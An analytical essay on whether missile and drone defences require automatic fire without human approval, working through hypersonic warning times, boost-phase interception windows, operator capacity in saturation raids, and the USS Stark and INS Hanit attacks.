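Many officials and analysts believe that hypersonic missiles leave a nation under attack less time to respond. RAND's *Hypersonic Missile Nonproliferation* warns that they further compress this time, and that their spread could lead other powers to keep their strategic forces on hair-trigger readiness. In Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017), the RAND engineer Richard Moore said that hypersonic cruise missiles, which are powered throughout their flight, could reach targets in as little as six minutes, and that gliders would arrive with little or no warning. Ballistic missile warheads, the usual comparison, coast through space on a predictable arc and give 20 to 30 minutes' warning, according to DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*.

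Tracy and Wright tested the claim about speed by modelling a glider and a ballistic missile launched on the same rocket. They based the glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. A ballistic missile on its most energy-efficient path climbs more than 1,000 kilometres, which lengthens its trip. On a "depressed" trajectory, it stays lower and takes a shorter route. The glider also takes a short route, but the air slows it down. If it starts at 6 kilometres a second, it loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres.

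Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived somewhat sooner than a ballistic missile on the efficient path but later than one on the depressed path. For a target 8,500 kilometres away, Tracy and Wright calculated a flight time of about 21 minutes for a depressed-trajectory missile with a light nuclear warhead. A rough estimate from their drag figures is about 28 minutes for the glider. Countries that face long-range ballistic missiles were therefore already exposed to flight times shorter than the glider's.

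The defender's warning time depends on its sensors. A warhead near the top of a 1,000-kilometre arc rises above a ground radar's horizon more than 3,000 kilometres away, about ten minutes before impact. A glider stays below that horizon until it is within several hundred kilometres. For a country with only radars near the target, Moore's concern is largely right, although "no warning" overstates it.

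The United States and Russia also have satellites with heat sensors, which would detect the large rocket that launches a glider and then the glider itself, whose skin reaches well over 1,000 degrees. Tracy and Wright estimate that the older American satellites could detect a glider with a starting speed of 6 kilometres a second for the first 19 minutes of its glide, or about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer ones could follow it for nearly all of the glide. Tracy and Wright conclude that such weapons are unlikely to meaningfully reduce the time for a response.

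That conclusion holds better for warning than for the decision window. By the time the glider is too cool for the newer satellites to detect, it has slowed to about 1.6 kilometres a second but can still travel 400 kilometres forward or turn up to 200 kilometres to one side, so the area under threat is about the size of Pennsylvania. Government officials would have known for many minutes that an attack was under way, but the people on a particular ship or base in that area might not know it was the target until its radar picked up the glider. In the example above, they would then have two to five minutes.

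Breaking Defense (2021) pointed out that the modelling does not apply to hypersonic cruise missiles, that the HTV-2 last flew in 2011, and that newer designs with better performance could change the results significantly. The modelling also concerns intercontinental flight, whereas several weapons in development have shorter ranges. At those ranges, the older alternative is often a subsonic cruise missile, which takes about two hours to fly 2,000 kilometres. A weapon averaging 3 kilometres a second covers that distance in eleven minutes. If the defender can see both from launch, the faster weapon leaves it much less time to prepare. If it relies on a ship's radar, the subsonic missile may still be the one that appears only 90 seconds before impact.

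### Where could 90 seconds come from?

The Pentagon's Emil Michael repeated his 90-second figure in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026). He applied it to a barrage of missiles flying at hypersonic speed and to Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which would fire some of its interceptors from orbit.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies in three phases. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives three to five minutes for the boost phase, while the engines burn, and 20 to 30 minutes for the midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts through space. The terminal phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute. The physicist Frederick Lamb, who chaired that study, puts it at about 30 seconds in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026). Michael's 90 seconds fit only the boost phase, which also agrees with his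 account on the All-In podcast of when the time runs out. Midcourse is far too long, and the terminal phase is too short and takes place in the air.

The physicists' timetable for the Hwasong-18, a North Korean missile with solid fuel, shows how those seconds go:

1. About 30 seconds after launch, satellites detect the missile.
2. At 45 seconds, computers have estimated its path well enough to aim an interceptor.
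3. Between 145 and 165 seconds, the last useful moment for a hit passes. The earlier limit applies if the defence must also protect Alaska.
4. At about 170 seconds, the engines burn out.

The time between the earliest possible shot and the last useful hit is 100 to 120 seconds. For the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns longer, it is 195 to 220 seconds. Ninety seconds is therefore a reasonable, if slightly low, figure for a fast-burning missile. But almost all of that time is interceptor flight time, the *F* in the equation. The American Physical Society uses "decision time" for any further delay in which people or computers check whether the object is an ICBM, some other rocket or a deception, and sets it to zero in its basic case.

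A defender can gain decision time by putting more interceptors in orbit. Each one circles the Earth and is usually too far from the launch to help, so the number required depends on the area each can cover in the time available. Against a solid-fuel missile, taking 30 seconds to decide cuts the interceptor's longest possible flight from 120 seconds to 90. Because an interceptor needs about 40 seconds to get up to speed, its reach falls by roughly 30 percent and the area it covers by about half. The Society's more detailed estimate is that a defence against one Hwasong-18 would need at least 1,600 interceptors with no decision time and 3,600 with 30 seconds. Against one Hwasong-15, the number rises only from 400 to 500.

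The 2,000 extra interceptors would cost $40 billion to $65 billion to deploy, based on the Society's estimate of $8 billion to $13 billion for 400. Cheaper commercial launches might reduce that. The lack of time for a human decision is therefore partly a choice about how much to spend, and the 30 seconds may be worth having whether a person or a computer uses them. The American Physical Society's *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of a talk by Lamb, estimates that a defence would usually need 30 seconds or more after the first possible shot to determine whether a rocket is an ICBM on an attack path. It warns that so little time increases the risk of firing by mistake.

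In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) calculate how many interceptors a defence would need if the first one left 15, 30 or 45 seconds after the attacker's launch. The 15-second case assumes a breakthrough in sensors and leaves "functionally no decision time." They warn that a system this fast might shoot at a peaceful space launch or a research rocket.

An attacker can also shorten the window. Stein and colleagues recall a 1990 argument by the physicist Richard Garwin that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burn for only 100 seconds if it accepted a lighter payload. If the earliest shot still came at 45 seconds, the interceptor would have at most 55 seconds to fly. Its reach would fall from about 400 kilometres to 140, and the defence would need roughly eight times as many interceptors. Automatic fire cannot make up for that, because the calculation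 already allows no time for a human decision.

Michael's figure therefore gives premise 1 real support for boost-phase defence, but other parts of his account do less to support it. He told Pirate Wires that it would be impractical to station people in space to see and shoot the missile within 90 seconds. People on the ground could do this, since a radio signal reaches low orbit in a small fraction of a second. He also suggested using AI to tell decoys from missiles. Decoys mostly appear after the boost phase, when the defender has 20 minutes or more and the problem is telling the objects apart.

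The figure also fits hypersonic gliders poorly. A glider separates from its rocket at the end of the boost phase, but it then has a long flight through air, where light decoys would quickly fall behind. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, wants its orbiting interceptors to engage missiles in the glide phase as well as in boost and midcourse. It aims to demonstrate them by 2028. According to Defense Daily, the decision on production will wait until a prize competition has shown whether they are affordable. No country has yet deployed an orbiting interceptor, the weapon in the best-known example of a threat too fast for people.

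### Rockets fired at a vehicle

Active protection systems have the least time to react. Armies already use these systems, such as Israel's Trophy, to guard tanks and other vehicles against rockets and anti-tank missiles. A radar on the vehicle detects the incoming weapon, a computer predicts where it will hit, and a launcher fires a small charge or a spray of fragments to destroy it a short distance from the vehicle.

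A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 300 metres a second covers 100 metres in a third of a second. Human reaction time would use up most of that, leaving less than a tenth of a second for the radar, computer and countermeasure. A crew member therefore has far too little time to approve the shot, and Premise 1 holds here without any argument about training or procedures. The crew can still switch the system on before driving into danger.

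### How long people take

The *AEGIS CIC Air Defense Simulation Thesis*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes how an Aegis crew's identification supervisor sends an electronic friend-or-foe challenge to an unknown aircraft and, when directed, queries or warns it. A spoken warning is useful only if the pilot has time to hear it and respond, so the whole procedure can easily take tens of seconds.

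The available timings cover only parts of the sequence from first detection to launch. In De Greef and Arciszewski's 2007 study, the Dutch officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to acknowledge a signal. The reports of Red Sea crews deciding within seconds concern only the choice of a response.

Even on these rough figures, the time for a human decision depends on the threat. Two to five minutes should be enough for a crew to decide about a slowed glider, particularly as no airliner flies at 25 kilometres or at five times the speed of sound. For ICBM launches, the basic design leaves no time for a person to decide. If the designers had allowed 30 seconds, a person could make a simple choice but would have little chance to question the sensor data.

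A subsonic sea-skimmer leaves 70 seconds, so even a crew as slow as the Dutch officer would have time left after acknowledging the alarm. If the captain wants the first hit at 10 kilometres, the window is 33 seconds, almost exactly that officer's average response time. Perhaps half the time, the window would close before he had acknowledged the alarm, let alone considered whether to fire.

The supersonic sea-skimmer is the hardest case to classify. Thirteen seconds may be enough for a crew that expects an attack and has already agreed on what to do, but it is too short for a crew that must first work out what is happening. A radar aircraft that reported the missile from 400 kilometres away would give that crew about six more minutes.

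## Do saturation raids and drone swarms overwhelm human decisions?

The timings so far are for a crew facing a single missile. A saturation raid brings more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one. Twenty slow drones can overwhelm a crew that would have had plenty of time to decide about any one of them. Adding a second officer helps when there are too many decisions, but it doesn't give the crew more time to decide about a supersonic missile.

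### How many targets a crew can handle

Suppose that *m* operators each need *s* seconds to decide about one target, and that they have *T* seconds before firing becomes useless. Together they can handle *N* targets:

*N* = *mT*/*s*

An operator who has a decision window of 60 seconds (*T* here, *W* in the missile equation) and takes 10 seconds per target can handle six targets. If eight drones appear together, the operator won't get to the last two in time.

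Automatic fire removes the human decision time altogether, but there are other ways to raise the number:

| Change | Operators | Window | Time per decision | Targets handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 60 s | 10 s | 6 |
| Two more operators | 3 | 60 s | 10 s | 18 |
| Longer detection range | 1 | 180 s | 10 s | 18 |
| A simpler identification rule | 1 | 60 s | 5 s | 12 |
| Approval in groups of 20 | 1 | 60 s | 20 s per group | 60 |

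Real crews will often do worse than this. If a single officer must approve every shot, *m* is 1 no matter how many sailors are on watch. Decisions also take longer when the sky is crowded. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer commander described how sailors select an unknown object, check it and challenge it again. He called this hard with a couple of aircraft, "really hard" with 15, and even harder with missiles and drones mixed in.

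When targets arrive in a stream, their rate of arrival matters more than their total number. The operator in the example can deal with six a minute for as long as concentration lasts, so several hundred drones spread over a night need not overwhelm anyone.

### Approving a whole group

With group approval, a person still decides whether to fire, but judges a whole formation rather than each track. A single approval might cover 20 tracks on the same course at the same speed.

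An operator who judges tracks as a group is less able to tell harmless ones from threats. Suppose that one track in 100, scattered at random, is something harmless, such as a friendly drone or a light aircraft. A group of 20 has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 50 has a 39 percent chance. An operator who examined each track might notice it, but one who looks only at the cluster probably will not. If software assigns tracks to the group, it also does most of the identifying. Designers could have the software set aside any track that does not fit, such as one on an airline route, so that the operator can use the time saved by grouping to examine those tracks.

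American soldiers in the Middle East saved time by simplifying identification. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes an Army brigade that defended eight bases against one-way attack drones, which explode on hitting their target. At first, soldiers had to confirm each drone by its appearance or electronic signature before firing. At al-Tanf in Syria in October 2023, this took too long, and a drone hit the base. The brigade then began to judge objects by location, course, altitude, range and speed. It treated as hostile anything heading for the base through closed airspace at the speed and height of known enemy drones.

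This was quicker, but it worked least well in the corridors American aircraft used for landing. Militants identified those corridors and programmed drones to fly along them.

### When the weapons are the limit

Faster decisions help only if the weapons can keep up. A gun or launcher needs time to aim, fire and aim again, and its ammunition runs out. Suppose a base has one gun that needs 15 seconds per drone and an operator who can approve six engagements a minute. The gun can engage only four drones a minute, so automatic fire would gain nothing. With a second gun, the base could engage eight, and the operator would become the limit.

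Pettyjohn and Campbell expect large attacks to defeat any defence that engages drones one at a time, because the defence will run out of interceptors or be unable to re-aim fast enough. They recommend using AI to identify drones and choose weapons faster, and high-power microwaves to disable many drones at once. Microwaves also reduce the number of decisions, since a person could approve one burst against a formation instead of 200 separate shots. But microwave weapons have a very short range, and by September 2025 no US military service had made a microwave or laser weapon fully operational.

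### Large raids and true swarms

Defence companies often call any large group of drones a swarm. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, reserve the word for drones that share one picture of the situation and decide together, without a central controller or a lead drone. By their definition, 500 drones would be a swarm if they divided the targets among themselves and kept doing so after jamming cut them off from their operators, but not if they flew a scripted formation under one person's control. Bates and Quick had seen no evidence of a true swarm anywhere. Bates runs a company that sells software for this kind of coordination, so she has a commercial interest in the strict definition.

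A defender may not be able to tell a swarm from other groups of drones. *Defining the Swarm*, from the NATO-linked air power centre JAPCC, notes that an observer cannot determine how a group coordinates its movements. It advises treating drones that seem to operate together as a swarm unless proven otherwise.

Drones that coordinate with each other make the defender's problem harder. They can arrive together from several directions, so the defender has to make all the decisions at about the same time. They can also change targets as some of them are lost, so an operator's judgement about which drone to shoot first may be out of date within seconds. Planners can make ordinary drones arrive together by timing the launches, but drones on fixed routes cannot adapt after launch.

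Pettyjohn and Campbell included a swarm of about 220 small drones in a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan. If defenders had one minute to respond and needed ten seconds per drone, they would need 37 operators to approve each engagement individually. The exercise tested how players planned a defence and did not measure how quickly people decide.

### What limited the defence in recent raids

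The American bases come closest to a test of manual control. Between October 2023 and February 2024 the brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones, and soldiers did everything by hand. They had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone, and the software could require as many as 14 menu choices and clicks before an interceptor launched. Most of the radars had a range of only four miles. Al-Asad in Iraq had a better radar with a range of twelve miles, and the base stopped 39 drones in a row. Against a Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies at 115 miles an hour, the extra eight miles give soldiers about four more minutes of warning.

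Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that this manual process will fail against larger attacks. They may be right, but the brigade never faced such an attack. Most drones came alone or in pairs, and the largest attack consisted of five drones arriving 15 minutes apart. The only attack that killed Americans, at the Tower 22 outpost in Jordan, involved a single drone. The radar detected it, but the crew dismissed it as "possibly birds or trash" without investigating, and not because they had too many decisions to make.

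Crews in the Red Sea had to make some decisions quickly, but not many at once. USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over ten hours in October 2023, or about one every half-hour, according to TWZ's *USS Carney's Red Sea Operations Highlight 5-Inch Deck Gun's Anti-Air Capability*. Engagements with anti-ship ballistic missiles lasted only nine to 20 seconds, the ship's commander said in Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. Sailors in the ship's command centre identified threats and approved firing orders. Later raids were larger and mixed missiles with drones, which an officer told Ziezulewicz "just act like airplanes". An American cruiser shot down an American fighter during one of these raids.

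The Navy also ran short of missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell count 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors among those it fired, and the total cost exceeded a billion dollars. The Navy secretary called the remaining stocks "dangerously low".

Russia launched its largest raid on Ukraine on May 13 and 14, 2026. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Russia used 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, and that defenders stopped 94 percent of the drones and 73 percent of the missiles, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses 1,567 drones and 56 missiles in attacks* (2026). OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, puts the number of missiles at 64. The attack killed 24 people in Kyiv, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*.

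Based on the launch times in Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push*, Russia launched an average of 1.2 drones a minute across Ukraine during the day and slightly less than one weapon a minute overnight. At ten seconds each, one operator working without rest could in principle have approved every shot. In practice, many drones may converge on one city at once, and several crews may have to decide about the same drone as it crosses their areas. But Ukraine also has many crews working in parallel, including truck-mounted gun teams, missile batteries, jamming units and drone units.

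The defenders did best against drones, the most numerous weapons. Overnight, they stopped 652 drones and 41 missiles, while 23 drones and 15 missiles hit, according to Michigan Public (2026). If crews had simply had too many targets to consider, more of the drones should have got through, unless the crews were prioritizing missiles. Zelenskyy named ballistic missiles as a key challenge, and in late November he was still pressing partners for promised interceptors, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

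The November figures also indicate that speed matters. In one week, Ukraine stopped 77 percent of jet-powered Shaheds and 91 percent of the other drones. Crews may have had too little time to decide about the faster drones, or their interceptors may have been too slow to catch them.

Ukraine sends raids of similar size into Russia. In late November, 462 drones flew toward the Moscow region over eight hours, or about one a minute, according to unverified Russian figures in Fakti.bg's *Russia reports massive Ukrainian attack involving 1,246 drones*. AP's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) gives reasons for Russia's difficulties other than a shortage of human decisions. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, cited the country's size and air defences designed for other targets, and the report noted that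 radar struggles to spot low-flying drones.

The United Arab Emirates faced more ballistic missiles in less time. It detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). By March 3 it had intercepted 172 of 186 ballistic missiles and 755 of 812 drones, according to official figures collected by Reuters (2026). Only one of the missiles landed on its territory. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann estimated that the country may have used 20 to 40 percent of its ballistic missile interceptors in the first 48 hours, Hvylya reported.

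The Emirati figures do not show who or what authorised the shots. People may have kept up, or the batteries may have fired automatically, so the high success rate is not evidence about human capacity.

More information is public about Israel. Ohana reports in *'There are nights we'll never forget'* that a commander and four interception officers work each shift at the centre that controls the Arrow system, which intercepts long-range ballistic missiles, and that one person decides when to press the button. A missile from Iran or Yemen can arrive in about ten minutes, but some decisions to launch an interceptor must be made within seconds. Political and military leaders decide beforehand which areas to protect first and which interceptors to use, and may revise these orders every hour.

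Software also reduces the number of decisions. Moshe Patel, then head of Israel's missile defence organisation, explained in CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* (2023) that the systems predict where each rocket will land and ignore those heading for empty ground. They also divide targets among themselves automatically, although an operator can intervene. It is unclear from these accounts how often officers make a real choice rather than accept what the software proposes.

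There is no clear evidence that weapons got through in any of these raids because people could not approve shots fast enough. Interceptors were a more visible problem for Ukraine, the Emirates and the US Navy. This does not prove that human decisions were never the limit, because militaries rarely publish how long each decision to fire took, and some of the defences may have been in automatic mode.

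### Ukraine's shortage of operators

Advocates of autonomy also point to Ukraine's shortage of people. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, and that frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. Such losses reduce *m*, so each remaining operator has more targets.

Several of Ukraine's responses keep people in control but move them out of danger. In the near term, Ukraine aims to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country. Operators also remotely controlled the armed ground robots that held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025.

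According to the article, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. That is plausible, but the article gives no interception figures for Octopus and does not compare it with interceptors that need approval.

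Automating the steering of interceptor drones could also save most of the time a pilot spends on each target, while the pilot still approves every one. Suppose a pilot has to steer each interceptor for five minutes until it hits. One pilot can then deal with at most 12 drones an hour. If the pilot chooses a target in ten seconds and the interceptor steers itself, the limit rises to 360 an hour.

The article also warns that human approval can become nominal. Its example is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that finds targets for offensive strikes. Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people still have to validate them.

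At ten seconds each, reviewing 12,000 targets would take one person about 33 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working a 40-hour week. A meaningful review therefore depends on how many people the army assigns to it, and an army this short of people may not assign 25. The example is also about choosing targets to attack, where a delay of some minutes is often tolerable, so it is weak evidence that air defences need automatic fire.

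### A missile in the middle of a raid

A raid can also use up the time a crew needs for a fast missile. The subsonic sea-skimmer leaves a 33-second window for an early hit. If the operator first has to consider three drones at ten seconds each, only three seconds remain for the missile.

Software can recover most of that time by moving the missile to the top of the list. The operator then loses at most the ten seconds it takes to finish the current decision, and the software needs no authority to fire. Reordering the list stops working when several fast missiles arrive together. In 33 seconds, one officer who needs ten seconds per target can approve only three shots, so a fourth missile gets through even if everyone performs perfectly.

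Premise 1 therefore holds for a raid when more weapons reach one place within a single window of time than the crew there can consider, even with extra operators, simpler rules and a well-ordered list. Four well-timed missiles aimed at one ship can do this, whereas more than 1,500 drones spread across a country over a day may never do so.

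## Must the system make the switch, or can people make it earlier?

Four well-timed missiles may leave a ship no choice but to fire automatically. Premise 3 then depends on whether a captain should turn on automatic fire hours earlier, the navy should keep it on permanently, or the system should turn it on itself when the attack comes.

Suppose a ship is patrolling waters that friendly helicopters and airliners also use. At 18:00 the captain receives a warning that an attack is likely before midnight. A subsonic sea-skimming missile then comes over the horizon, leaving 33 seconds for a decision if the ship is to hit it 10 kilometres out.

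| Design | Missile at 20:00 | Missile at 02:00 | When the ship could fire automatically at the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain enables automatic mode from 18:00 to midnight | Fires at once | Crew has 33 seconds to notice, decide and switch | 6 hours a day |
| Always on | Fires at once | Fires at once | 24 hours a day |
| Self-switching | Fires if the trigger recognises the missile | Fires if the trigger recognises the missile | Whenever something meets the trigger condition |

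The last column may make self-switching look safer than it is. The trigger runs 24 hours a day, and it switches wrongly when the sensors have mistaken something harmless for a missile. An airliner that the software misreads at 03:00 is in danger under the second and third designs, but under the first it is safe unless a person also makes a mistake.

The first design does worse only in the 02:00 attack, which comes outside the hours the captain chose. The best evidence for self-switching therefore comes from attacks on ships that had a capable defence but had not switched it on.

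### USS Stark, 1987

On May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. The attack killed 37 sailors. The crew did not use the ship's Phalanx gun, interceptors or launchers for chaff (clouds of reflective material that draw radar-guided missiles away).

An American radar aircraft had reported the fighter to the Stark more than an hour earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official investigation, and the redacted copy from the U.S. Navy (2018) gives this sequence:

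- 20:50: The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet without telling the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence when the captain is elsewhere.
- 20:58: The Stark's own radar detects the fighter.
- 21:03: A sailor asks to radio a warning to the pilot. The officer answers, "No, wait".
- 21:05: The fighter turns toward the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away. Nobody in the command centre notices.
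- 21:07: The fighter launches the first missile. The officer sees that it has changed course and sends for the captain, whom nobody can find.
- 21:08: The fighter launches the second missile. The crew radios two warnings, and a sailor goes to arm the chaff launchers, which takes about 45 seconds.
- 21:09: The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later.

Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout. But the captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. He said he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

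The crew of the USS Stark had plenty of warning before an Iraqi fighter attacked, but they did not expect an attack and did not prepare for one. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day and had flown 330 anti-shipping missions in nine months, according to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. Three days before the attack, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had shown that people could prepare in time. When another Iraqi fighter approached, they turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff while waiting for the pilot to answer a radio call.

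Whether a trigger would have helped depends on which signal it used. One possible signal is the detection of an incoming missile. Phalanx searched for targets even in stand-by, but the Naval Institute found no indication that it detected either Exocet. Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* were troubled that the gun raised no alarm, which it should have done even in manual. If Phalanx did not detect the missiles, it could not have switched itself on in response. The missiles also came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the area the gun could cover, so it might have been unable to hit them unless the ship turned.

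A trigger for any unengaged hostile aircraft within a set range would probably have failed too. The radar aircraft had reported the fighter as "assumed friendly", so the fighter would not have counted as hostile. The Stark's automatic equipment for detecting and tracking aircraft was also out of order, and a sailor was tracking the fighter by hand.

The best candidate for a trigger is the fighter's radar, which, according to the Naval Institute, locked on to the ship about seven minutes before the first hit and again about a minute before. A trigger based on the first lock-on could have put Phalanx in automatic mode well before the missiles arrived. With so many Iraqi flights, Phalanx might have switched to automatic often, but the gun reaches only about a mile, so it would have endangered only aircraft that came very close. The software would still have had to recognise the signal correctly.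 The Los Angeles Times reported that the crew classified the fighter's radar as searching when it was 27 nautical miles away. The sailor monitoring these signals had also silenced the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily.

It is also unclear how much an earlier switch would have helped. Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons, "if properly employed", could have defended it without absorbing the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012) reports that a congressional committee found no action by the crew could have ruled out a hit, though some would have made one less likely. Brindel blamed the ship's radars and electronics in a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*.

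### INS Hanit, 2006

On July 14, 2006, Hezbollah fired anti-ship missiles at the Israeli warship INS Hanit off Beirut. One hit the ship and killed four sailors. The Hanit had Barak interceptors, which could engage missiles automatically, but they were off. Greenberg reports in *Inquiry* that the navy first explained this by saying that many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby and that it had not known Hezbollah had such missiles.

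A later committee led by Nir Maor, a reserve officer, found further failures. The Jerusalem Post reported that an officer had switched Barak off an hour before the attack without telling the captain. Military intelligence said it had told the navy about the missiles in 2003. On the morning of the attack, one naval official raised the possibility on a "gut feeling", and senior officers on the ship dismissed it as imaginary.

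The Hanit supports the case for automatic fire better than the Stark does. It was about 16 kilometres from the coast, and a missile flying at 0.8 to 0.9 times the speed of sound covers that in under a minute. Carlson's technical analysis, *Attack on INS Hanit!*, concludes that the missile came from directly behind the ship. The superstructure would have blocked the ship's Phalanx gun, even in automatic mode. Barak would have had a "fleeting chance", but only in automatic mode. Waiting for a person to approve the shot would probably have wasted that chance.

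A trigger would not have worked, however, if the Hanit's software had mistaken the missile for friendly aircraft. The navy's chief, David Ben Bashat, said that instruments on two other Israeli ships detected the missile but that it was taken for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. He concluded that nothing could have prevented the strike, although Maor's committee found that the navy should have thwarted it. A more sensitive trigger might have caught the missile but would have put the returning jets at greater risk. Height could have helped to distinguish the missile from the jets, since this type of missile cruises 20 or 30 metres above the water, but only if the sensors could measure height accurately.

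The sensors also had to be running. *Full details of the Hezbullah INS Hanit kill* (Herc the Merc, 2007), a forum post, reproduces a Defense News report on Maor's investigation. According to that report, the electronic warfare equipment for tracking incoming missiles was on standby, and the radar would have detected the missile if the crew had operated it properly.

Both cases support the part of premise 3 about human failure. Crews do leave good defences off, sometimes for sensible reasons. But in both cases they did so because of the danger to friendly aircraft, which is also a reason to distrust a trigger. An officer who turns Barak off to protect Israeli jets may well also disable a trigger that could turn it back on.

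### A test for self-switching

Self-switching pays when

*a* · *u* · *L* > *f* · *C*

- *a* is the rate of attacks.
- *u* is the chance that nobody has enabled the defence when an attack comes.
- *L* is the average loss that the trigger avoids in such an attack. It must allow for attacks that the trigger misses and for shots that miss.
- *f* is the rate of wrongful engagements that self-switching adds.
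- *C* is the average cost of a wrongful engagement.

This example uses invented numbers and counts losses in lives. A ship on a dangerous station faces one attack every ten years (*a* = 0.1), and its defence is off in a fifth of attacks (*u* = 0.2). An attack with the defence off would kill 30 people on average. The trigger and weapon together stop half of these attacks, saving an average of 15 lives per attack (*L* = 15). The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.2 × 15 = 0.3 lives a year. If self-switching adds one wrongful engagement per 1,000 years of service by one ship (*f* = 0.001) and each kills 150 people, the expected loss is 0.15 lives a year. This is half the expected saving, so self-switching is worthwhile on these numbers.

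The estimate most likely to reverse this conclusion is *f*, the rate of wrongful engagements, because it is so hard to measure. The conclusion changes if *f* is more than one in 500 ship-years. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that, a navy would need about 1,500 ship-years without a wrongful engagement, which would take 15 years with 100 ships on such stations.

A navy can change *u* much more easily. Suppose better procedures cut *u*, the chance that the defence is off when an attack comes, from 20 percent to 5 percent. The trigger would then save only 0.075 lives a year, half as many as would be lost because of it. A navy should therefore first try easier ways to get crews to enable their defences, and then judge whether a trigger would still be worthwhile.

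How much harm a mistake does also matters. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. With *C* at 290, the expected loss in the example rises to 0.29 lives a year, almost cancelling the benefit. The incident shows how bad one error can be, but because people made that decision, it isn't evidence of how often a trigger would err.

These estimates also affect one another. Brindel said an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims, in 1985 as he recalled, and that the Navy used the incident to train its captains in the Gulf to show restraint. Fear of a wrongful engagement may therefore have raised *u* before the Stark attack. He also thought the deaths on the Stark probably influenced the Vincennes's captain. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also mentioned the Stark as background to the shootdown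 in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A navy that estimates *u* or *f* just after a disaster may get a misleading answer.

### Alternatives to self-switching

Early warning from a radar aircraft or another ship can give the crew minutes or hours to enable the defence. Constant coverage is expensive, since several aircraft must take turns on station and each needs a working data link to the ship. Warning also fails if people misunderstand it. The Stark's crew had more than an hour's notice of an aircraft that everyone assumed was friendly, and the ships near the Hanit detected the missile but their crews did not recognise it.

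A navy's standing orders can tie automatic mode to an alert level, so that the crew does not have to decide each time. This costs little money, but higher alert levels tire crews and lengthen the periods in which the weapon could fire at the wrong aircraft. It also fails if people disagree about which level is in force. On the night the Stark was attacked, its captain believed the ship was at "Yellow", while the tactical action officer and the weapons control officer believed it was at the lower level, "White". Software could show the current level on every console and change the weapon's mode when the captain changes the level. It could also alert the captain whenever anyone turns a defence off, which would have exposed the problem on the Hanit an hour before the missile came.

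**Better displays.** After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe as a response to the attack on the Stark as well. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes one project, which began by studying the mistakes that experienced officers made in simulations. The officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered descending aircraft as climbing. They also stuck to their first judgement of a track when new information contradicted it, much as the Stark's officers kept assuming that the fighter would pass by.

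The researchers then built a display to help with these problems. It showed a track's past movements, listed the planned responses and the best time for each, and set out the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat. People still made the decisions. Eight teams of naval experts each completed four simulated peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous tracks. They used their usual equipment in two scenarios and added the new display in the other two. The study focused on commanding officers and tactical action officers.

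With the display, teams identified more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenarios, but not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or aim fire-control radar at more aircraft, so the display did not simply make them more aggressive.

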